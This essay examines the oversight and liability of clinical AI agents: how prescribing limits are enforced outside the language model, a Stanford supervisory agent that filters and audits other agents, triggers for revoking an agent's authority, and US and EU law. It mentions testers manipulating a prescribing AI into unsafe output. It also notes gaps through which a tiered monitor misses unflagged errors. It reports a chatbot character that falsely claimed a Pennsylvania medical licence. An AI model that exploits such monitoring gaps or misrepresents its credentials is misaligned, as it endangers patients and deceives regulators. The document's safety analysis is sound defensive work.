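In the last stage, sampling makes rare mistakes hard to find. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prescriptions a month are wrong. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one mistake, and a 5% sample, the minimum in Doctronic's agreement, has a 23% chance. Even if reviewers recognised every mistake they saw, they would need six months of 10% samples to have a 96% chance of finding at least one, and by then 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

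### Enforcing the limits outside the language model

An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times describes how outside testers manipulated an AI prescribing service into giving unsafe output. Software other than the language model must therefore enforce the limits on prescribing, just as it enforces the emergency rules in triage.

In such a design, the model can propose an action but has no access to the pharmacy network. It fills in a form with the patient, drug, dose, quantity and reason. A separate program compares the form with the drug list, the verified identity and the last prescription, and sends it to the pharmacy only if every check passes. A drug that isn't on the list fails the check, whatever the patient writes in the chat. If a required fact is missing, the check also fails, and the case goes to a clinician.

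Like the emergency rules, these checks fail if the model records a fact wrongly, for example if a patient taking clopidogrel mentions "a bit of Advil for my knee" and the model doesn't record the ibuprofen. The program should therefore take the dose from the pharmacy record and have patients answer questions about exclusions by pressing buttons. It still can't detect when a patient presses the wrong button, which is one reason to keep a drug off the list if a single false answer could be fatal.

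### ADVOCATE and the agent that supervises other agents

ADVOCATE, ARPA-H's four-year, $62.7 million programme for patients with heart failure, is the most ambitious attempt to combine these protections. Doctors usually raise the doses of several heart-failure drugs in small steps, checking blood pressure, kidney function and potassium along the way. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page describes agents that would adjust medicines, appointments, diet and exercise on their own. These powers would be much broader than those Utah gives Doctronic, which can't change any dose.

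Three companies, Updoc, Atman and Tempus, are building the patient-facing agents. Updoc's agent handles the conversation, but a rules system built by clinicians must validate every action the agent proposes. For example, if the agent proposes a higher dose of spironolactone, which can push potassium dangerously high, the rules might require a recent potassium result below a set limit, an acceptable kidney test and no fainting. If the potassium result were two months old, the dose would stay the same until the patient had a new test or a clinician decided. Atman's fixed decision engine has a similar purpose. Tempus is extending a health app to analyse a patient's data more deeply when something important changes.

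Stanford University is building a supervisory agent to monitor the other agents once they are in use. It works in three stages, each needing more computing power than the last. The first filters out unusual cases, the second applies rules, and the third is an auditing agent that investigates in depth and gives a reason for each claim it makes. If the agents take 10,000 actions a day, the first two stages might leave 50 for the auditor, few enough for clinicians to read its findings.

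The saving comes with a risk if each stage passes on only the cases it flags as suspicious. The first filter might not flag an ordinary dose based on another patient's kidney test, and the later stages would never check it. As with human review, the supervisor should also check a random sample of unflagged cases. It also needs to be able to block an action, since a clinician may not read an alert until the day after the dose is given.

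ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the systems independently. Duke University will test them across five health systems. Kaiser Permanente plans to run them first in shadow mode, in which the agent makes decisions that don't take effect. Researchers can then compare its decisions with clinicians' without risk to patients, but they can't see how patients would respond to its advice. Kaiser also plans randomised trials, which can measure that response.

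The companies must apply to the FDA by about September 2028, but authorisation could come later or not at all. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the Doctronic pilot began. ADVOCATE comes closer to requiring evidence first. Utah's approach produces evidence from real patients years sooner, but it is easier to justify for an acne cream than for a heart medicine.

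### When the agent should lose authority again

Utah's rules for its diagnosis-and-treatment pilots require a company to report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The agent then stops acting on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

Changes that haven't yet hurt anyone need a response too. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in a commentary that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, as TechTarget reports. A service could set rules like these in advance:

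| Event | What the agent loses | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm that the treatment may have caused | All authority to act without prior approval | Known cause, tested correction and the regulator's consent |
| Missed hard stop without harm | Authority over the affected drugs or patients | Check of past cases for the same fault, and new tests |
| New model or new instructions | All authority to act without prior approval | Replay of old cases, then a new series of reviewed patients |
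| New safety warning about a drug | Authority to prescribe that drug | Updated rules that clinicians have approved |
| Pharmacy or identity check unavailable | Authority to prescribe until the check works | Working connection |

After a model update, the count of reviewed patients should restart at zero. Replaying old cases is quick and can expose obvious faults, but it can't show what patients would tell the new model, because their recorded answers respond to the old model's questions. The developer should also fix the model version in the agreement so that a supplier can't replace the model unnoticed.

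The same caution applies when a company wants more authority. Nolla is exploring birth control and hopes to treat patients from the age of 13. A good record with acne creams would be poor evidence that it can safely prescribe contraceptive pills, some of which can cause blood clots, so each new kind of treatment should begin at the first stage.

Suspending an agent's authority to renew prescriptions can itself put patients at risk. If a renewal service pauses on a Friday, some patients may run out of heart medicine by Sunday. The service should keep a list of patients who need a refill soon and have enough physicians on call to handle their requests the same day.

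## Who is responsible when care passes between agent and clinician

Suppose the case of the 58-year-old had gone wrong. At 23:38 the patient writes "bad indigestion, feeling sick and clammy". The language model records indigestion and nausea but not "clammy" as sweating, so the emergency rule never applies. At 23:45 the agent queues the case as routine, with a review due within an hour. The only doctor on duty has 31 other cases open and reaches this one at 01:10. The doctor reads a summary that leaves out the sweating and, a minute later, approves advice to take an antacid. By morning the patient has had a major heart attack.

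Responsibility here involves four separate questions: who had control (the power to change what happened next), who had a duty to take reasonable care of the patient, who pays for the harm, and who must report and repair the fault. In the table, one company developed the agent, and another, the operator, runs the service and employs the doctor. Courts have decided few such cases, so the entries are a suggested allocation, not settled law.

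| | Before handover (23:38–23:45) | In the queue (23:45–01:10) | After acceptance (from 01:10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Operator, through software that the developer built | Operator, which sets staffing and deadlines | Doctor, within the limits of what the screen shows |
| Duty to the patient | Operator | Operator | Doctor and operator |
| Pays for harm | Operator, which recovers money from the developer for the missed symptom | Operator, for having too few doctors | Operator or the doctor's insurer, with a share from the developer |
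| Reports and repairs | Developer corrects how the model records symptoms; operator searches past cases for the same fault | Operator adds doctors or accepts fewer patients | Doctor reports the error; operator changes the screen and the time allowed per case |

An agent can be in charge of a task, such as watching the chat, but it can't pay compensation or lose a licence. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue that it can't hold moral responsibility either, because a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. Whether or not machines can be conscious, a person or organisation has to answer for every task the agent is in charge of.

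### Four ways to assign responsibility

One position is that physicians are responsible for everything they approve. This is close to current practice in the United States. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most states healthcare providers remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. The best argument for this position is that the patient can identify one licensed, insured person, who has a strong reason to read carefully before approving anything. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from an insurance viewpoint, advises doctors to record why they agreed or disagreed with the software.

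The main objection is that physicians can't vouch for information they can't check. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) reports an example from the American Medical Association (AMA) in which software makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis.

Some researchers doubt that physician approval improves care. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a 2026 viewpoint in *JAMA* predicting that AI alone will probably do better than physicians working with AI on medicine's thinking tasks. If so, the physician's signature would give patients someone to sue without making the advice safer. The viewpoint is a weak basis for removing doctors from review today, because it is a forecast and two of its authors run or invest in health AI companies.

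Under a second position, the developer or operator is responsible for what the agent does alone, because these companies can prevent the fault with the least work. The developer can correct how the agent handles "clammy" once for all later patients. Doctors who spent three more minutes on each of 200 cases a day to catch such faults would need 3,650 extra hours a year. The AMA takes a similar view in its October 2026 framework for clinical agents, which assigns accountability by authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

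In November the AMA also called for laws requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. It wants hospitals and insurers to be held responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product. The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from these rules, but its principle is sound.

It is hard to separate what the agent did from the influence of the patient, the operator and the supplier of the underlying model. Scott Winters is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised him to stay in a recliner before he nearly died of a blood clot in the lung. Gillespie argues in *Don't Blame AI for Your Own Medical Problems* that Winters was responsible for his own health, since ChatGPT tells users to consult a doctor. That argument has some force for a general chatbot but much less for a clinical agent, because its operator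 invites patients to rely on it.

Liability could also make developers too cautious. In the earlier 1,000-patient example, the more cautious agent caught one more emergency but raised 49 more false alarms. A developer who pays for missed emergencies, but not for clinicians' time, would choose that agent.

Some proposals would license the agent somewhat like a clinician. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law from a US think tank, creates a new type of licensed provider that must carry malpractice cover and a bond, which is a financial guarantee for claims. According to the institute's summary, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, new entrants would spend two years under strict supervision on a provisional licence. Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would set up a "board of autonomous medical practice" to oversee such providers. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*,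 a draft from a group that writes model bills for state legislators, adds state-funded payment for their services.

Supporters argue that patients already use medical apps that no one inspects or insures, and that a licence would give them recourse. The Cicero Institute adds that health insurers have no way to pay for an unlicensed agent's services, so patients who can't pay cash go without. A licence could also cover only certain tasks. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, compares one such proposal with the rules for doctors. Each health system would decide which of the licensed tasks the agent may do locally. The agent would retake updated tests every year, and the health system could switch it off if it fell below set thresholds. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects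 Fade* describes a related proposal in which a national Office of Clinical AI Oversight would issue the licences.

Nurses and physicians quoted in AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* fear that licensing would let software take over clinicians' work and weaken protection for patients. The Cicero Institute's director for health policy told the Associated Press that the resistance comes mainly from economic fears. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since AFT is a union with many members in healthcare and the institute's founder also co-founded the AI software company Palantir.

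A deeper objection to licensing agents is that licensing works on people because they fear losing their livelihood and don't change overnight. An agent has no livelihood to lose, and an update can change how it treats thousands of patients at once. Any licence should therefore bind the company and cover only one version of the agent. The Cicero Institute's plan to regulate the service instead of the code would allow this.

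Finally, the companies can divide responsibility by contract. They know the system better than a court, and they can agree in advance who pays for false alarms, late reviews or a faulty update. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and AI laboratories over who controls agents and who is responsible for them. He said in October that Utah was considering shared liability, and he sees Doctronic's purchase of malpractice insurance as a sign that technology companies may accept some of the liability.

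The objection to assigning responsibility by contract is that the patient never signed the contract, and the company with more bargaining power may have written it. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, under which a clinic might have to cover the vendor's losses even when the vendor's software caused them.

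In remote care, the patient should be able to claim from the operator for the whole harm, whether it was caused before, during or after a handover. This is because the operator took the patient in, chose the agent and set the staffing. The operator can then recover money from the developer or the doctor's insurer under a contract that assigns liability based on who had control at the time. Small operators would need compulsory insurance for this to work, because a single serious claim could bankrupt them.

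### Reviewers who absorb the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who are blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, but here the people blamed shield the technology and the company behind it. In 2024 Lawton and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, legally liable for decisions they barely influence.

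For example, the only name on the antacid advice is that of the doctor who approved it. Reading 32 cases at three minutes each takes 96 minutes, so the doctor could not have met the one-hour deadline for all of them. The summary also omitted the decisive symptom.

One reply is that the doctor could have opened the transcript, refused to approve the advice or reported the workload. Patients would have little reason to trust a profession that excused its members for signing what they hadn't read. This argument is persuasive if doctors can refuse without risking their jobs, and if refusing doesn't leave 31 other patients with no one to care for them.

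Another reply is that malpractice law generally holds doctors to the standard of a reasonably careful doctor in the same circumstances, so a doctor who missed an error that careful colleagues would also have missed should win the case. But a lawsuit can take years even if the doctor wins, and the operator holds most of the evidence about the circumstances. Results from seeded test cases would help, because missing an error is weak evidence of carelessness if reviewers usually catch 60% of similar errors, but much stronger evidence if they catch 98%.

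Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) warns telehealth companies that human review may offer them little legal protection if it is nominal, late or unable to change the recommendation.

The AMA also wants legal protection for physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's report on its November policy, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Omeljančiuk and colleagues likewise want doctors to keep authority over the software and to be free from forced automation. But if a tool demonstrably reduces errors, they consider refusing to use it without justification a failure of professional responsibility. The law should protect only doctors who had a reasonable ground for rejecting the advice, because blanket protection would also cover one who cancelled the 58-year-old's ambulance without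 reading the case.

### Physicians and nurses expect to stay responsible

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) found in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* that clinicians don't expect their responsibility to shrink as software takes over more of the work. The researchers interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Each interview lasted about 30 to 45 minutes and began with a short explanation of AI agents.

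One physician said that even if the system made the decision that led to an error, "in the end it's still me who is responsible". The nurses talked more about spotting the software's mistakes and dealing with the consequences. One said that a patient harmed by AI would come to the staff about it. Another feared that work would never be finished, because the system would keep running in the background after a shift.

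The clinicians were more willing to delegate scheduling and documentation than decisions involving risk or judgement. Several expected to spend the time saved on routine work checking the software. They asked for a record of what the agent had done, the power to override it, and clear limits on what it could do without approval.

The 25 participants were volunteers, talking mostly about systems they had not yet used, so the study can't show how common their views are. They also described what they expected, which may differ from what they thought was fair. Still, a service can't assume that its clinicians will stop feeling responsible for a case just because the agent is handling it. The staff schedule should show when each clinician's responsibility ends and who takes over.

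### United States: licences, waivers and the FDA

States license clinicians, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A clinical agent is software that does a clinician's work, so both could regulate it, or each could leave it to the other.

Pennsylvania tested the first route on 1 May 2026, when its State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, whose platform lets users create and chat with fictional characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator told a character called Emilie, described as a doctor of psychiatry, about feeling sad, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot raised the possibility of depression, offered to book an assessment, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania, and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the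 character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The board asked the court to stop the unlicensed practice of medicine. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, the board doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured. The case relies on no AI-specific law (Mondaq, *Character Flaw*). The company says its characters are fictional and points to its disclaimers. The case was still pending in August (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026, *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*).

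Emilie was a role-playing character, not a remote-care service, so a ruling might depend only on the false licence. But Holland & Knight note that offering a diagnosis or recommending treatment can count as unauthorised practice in many states. An agent that never calls itself a doctor could still break such a law.

Utah's waivers remove part of that risk for the companies in its pilots by suspending enforcement of specified state licensing rules. According to Holland & Knight, the waivers don't license the AI, set aside federal law, shield anyone from malpractice claims or change the standard of care. A patient harmed by an automatic refill could therefore still sue. The Associated Press reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI.

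By contrast, California's new AB 1979 bars AI from independently performing licensed clinical functions and requires licensed providers to use their own professional judgement when AI supports a decision. An agent that is allowed to renew a prescription in Utah could therefore break the law by doing the same in California. Two states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2025, and five others banned them in 2026.

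Disclosure rules also vary by state. Texas requires providers to tell patients when they use an AI system in a health service or treatment, according to the AMA's summary of state laws. In 2025, Utah passed two bills on disclosing the use of generative AI in clinical care. Since January 2026, California has regulated chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. These laws help patients find out that they are talking to software, but patients also need to know who is responsible for it. The agent's first message should name the operator and explain how to complain.

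The federal 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from device rules. To qualify, the software must support a healthcare professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA relaxed its reading somewhat in its January 2026 guidance. It said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

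A tool that summarises the 58-year-old's case for a doctor might qualify for the exemption. The agent that interviews the patient and tells them what to do would not, because the exemption covers support for professionals. It also excludes software that analyses medical images, so a doctor's approval alone would not qualify a tool that diagnoses from photographs.

Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* argues that Doctronic's prescribing software meets the FDA's definition of a device. Utah and Doctronic say that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA doesn't regulate medical practice, as the Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era* explains, but the software may still be a device.

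Whether the agent counts as a device affects how faults are corrected as well as whether it needs approval, because device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. If nobody treats the agent as a device, that federal duty doesn't apply. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Bettelheim reports that the agency is now considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices.

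### European Union: oversight and product liability

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for emergency patient triage and many medical devices that contain AI. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator would find it hard to meet these requirements with a lone doctor who has 32 open cases and a one-hour deadline.

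Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for systems on its list of high-risk uses, such as emergency triage, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system still applies from August 2026.

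The new Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the case is too technically complex for the patient to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link. It can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

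Under these rules, the 58-year-old could argue that an emergency agent that fails to recognize "clammy" is defective. The developer could not avoid the claim with a contract like the one in Alabama, because the directive bars terms that exclude or limit liability to the injured person. But the directive doesn't cover the overloaded queue or the doctor's decision if the software worked properly. Claims over those still fall under each country's negligence rules. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but has withdrawn it.

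### Across borders and where few clinicians are available

In the Pennsylvania case, the company had its main office in California, but the state applied its own law because the conversation reached an investigator in Harrisburg. Telehealth in the United States usually follows the same principle, with clinicians needing a licence in the state where the patient is. EU law on cross-border healthcare instead treats telemedicine as taking place in the country where the provider is established.

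The agent therefore has to ask where the patient is at the start of each contact, not just at registration. Suppose the 58-year-old is visiting family across the state line. The agent immediately calls an ambulance to that address, and the software searches for an overseeing clinician licensed there. If none is available, the agent hands the insulin question to the local emergency service. A clinician without the right licence should still tell the ambulance crew what they know, because withholding it could harm the patient.

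Where clinicians are scarce, there may be nobody to take over from the agent. Brown and Yamoah write that accountability usually follows whoever makes the decision, so it becomes unclear when no clinician reviews the software's result. In Tanzanian tuberculosis screening, a false negative could send a patient home untreated and infectious. According to a study they cite, no African country had implemented formal AI regulation as of 2024.

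Brown and Yamoah want human override to be a structural requirement for such systems. This requirement could deprive people of the only screening they can get, and an agent that finds most cases of tuberculosis may be much better than no test. Where clinicians are scarce, someone must still answer for mistakes, and more of that responsibility falls on the health programme or company that chose to run the software without clinicians.

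The supply of clinicians should also limit how many patients a service accepts. The agent in the earlier example escalated 117 of every 1,000 patients. If one nurse can handle 40 escalations a day by phone, the service can take about 340 patients a day for each nurse on duty. If it takes more, it won't have enough nurses to handle the escalations. For tests that can wait, the service can have a clinician in another district check a sample of the negative results and call back patients whose disease the software missed.

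### The records a service must keep

Nobody can assign responsibility for the missed heart attack if the only record is "approved by doctor, 01:11". The service needs a log that answers the four questions at each moment:

| Time | What the log records | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 23:38 | Patient's exact words and location; symptoms the model recorded; versions of the model, instructions and emergency rules | The model missed "clammy" before any doctor was involved |
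| 23:45 | Case queued as routine; operator in control; message shown to the patient: "A doctor will review this within an hour" | What the patient was waiting for, and that no doctor had the case |
| 00:45 | Deadline missed; one doctor on duty; number of cases open; no alert sent | The operator's staffing and software failed |
| 01:10 | Doctor's name, licence and acceptance; summary exactly as displayed; transcript not opened | When the doctor's duty began and what the doctor could see |
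| 01:11 | Antacid advice approved without edits after 65 seconds | How much checking took place |
| 01:12 | Advice delivered to the patient's phone, never opened | The antacid advice probably did not cause the harm; the missing ambulance may have |

If the last entry means the patient never read the advice, a lawyer can't argue that the antacid advice kept them at home. The claim would then depend on whether an ambulance at 23:40, or even at 01:11, would have saved heart muscle.

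The log must store what each person saw, because a summary regenerated later might differ. It should also record changes of control separately for each task. If a reviewer overrides the agent, the log should keep both versions and the reason. Staff should add corrections as new entries and never overwrite old ones.

The operator may have to defend itself with this log, so an independent party should hold a protected copy or a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. The patient and the doctor need access to the entries about their case. Without it, the doctor couldn't prove that the summary left out the sweating.

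The AI Act generally requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That is far too short, because the Product Liability Directive allows claims for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. Keeping medical conversations for a decade creates a privacy risk, so the service should encrypt them, restrict who can open them, and log every access.
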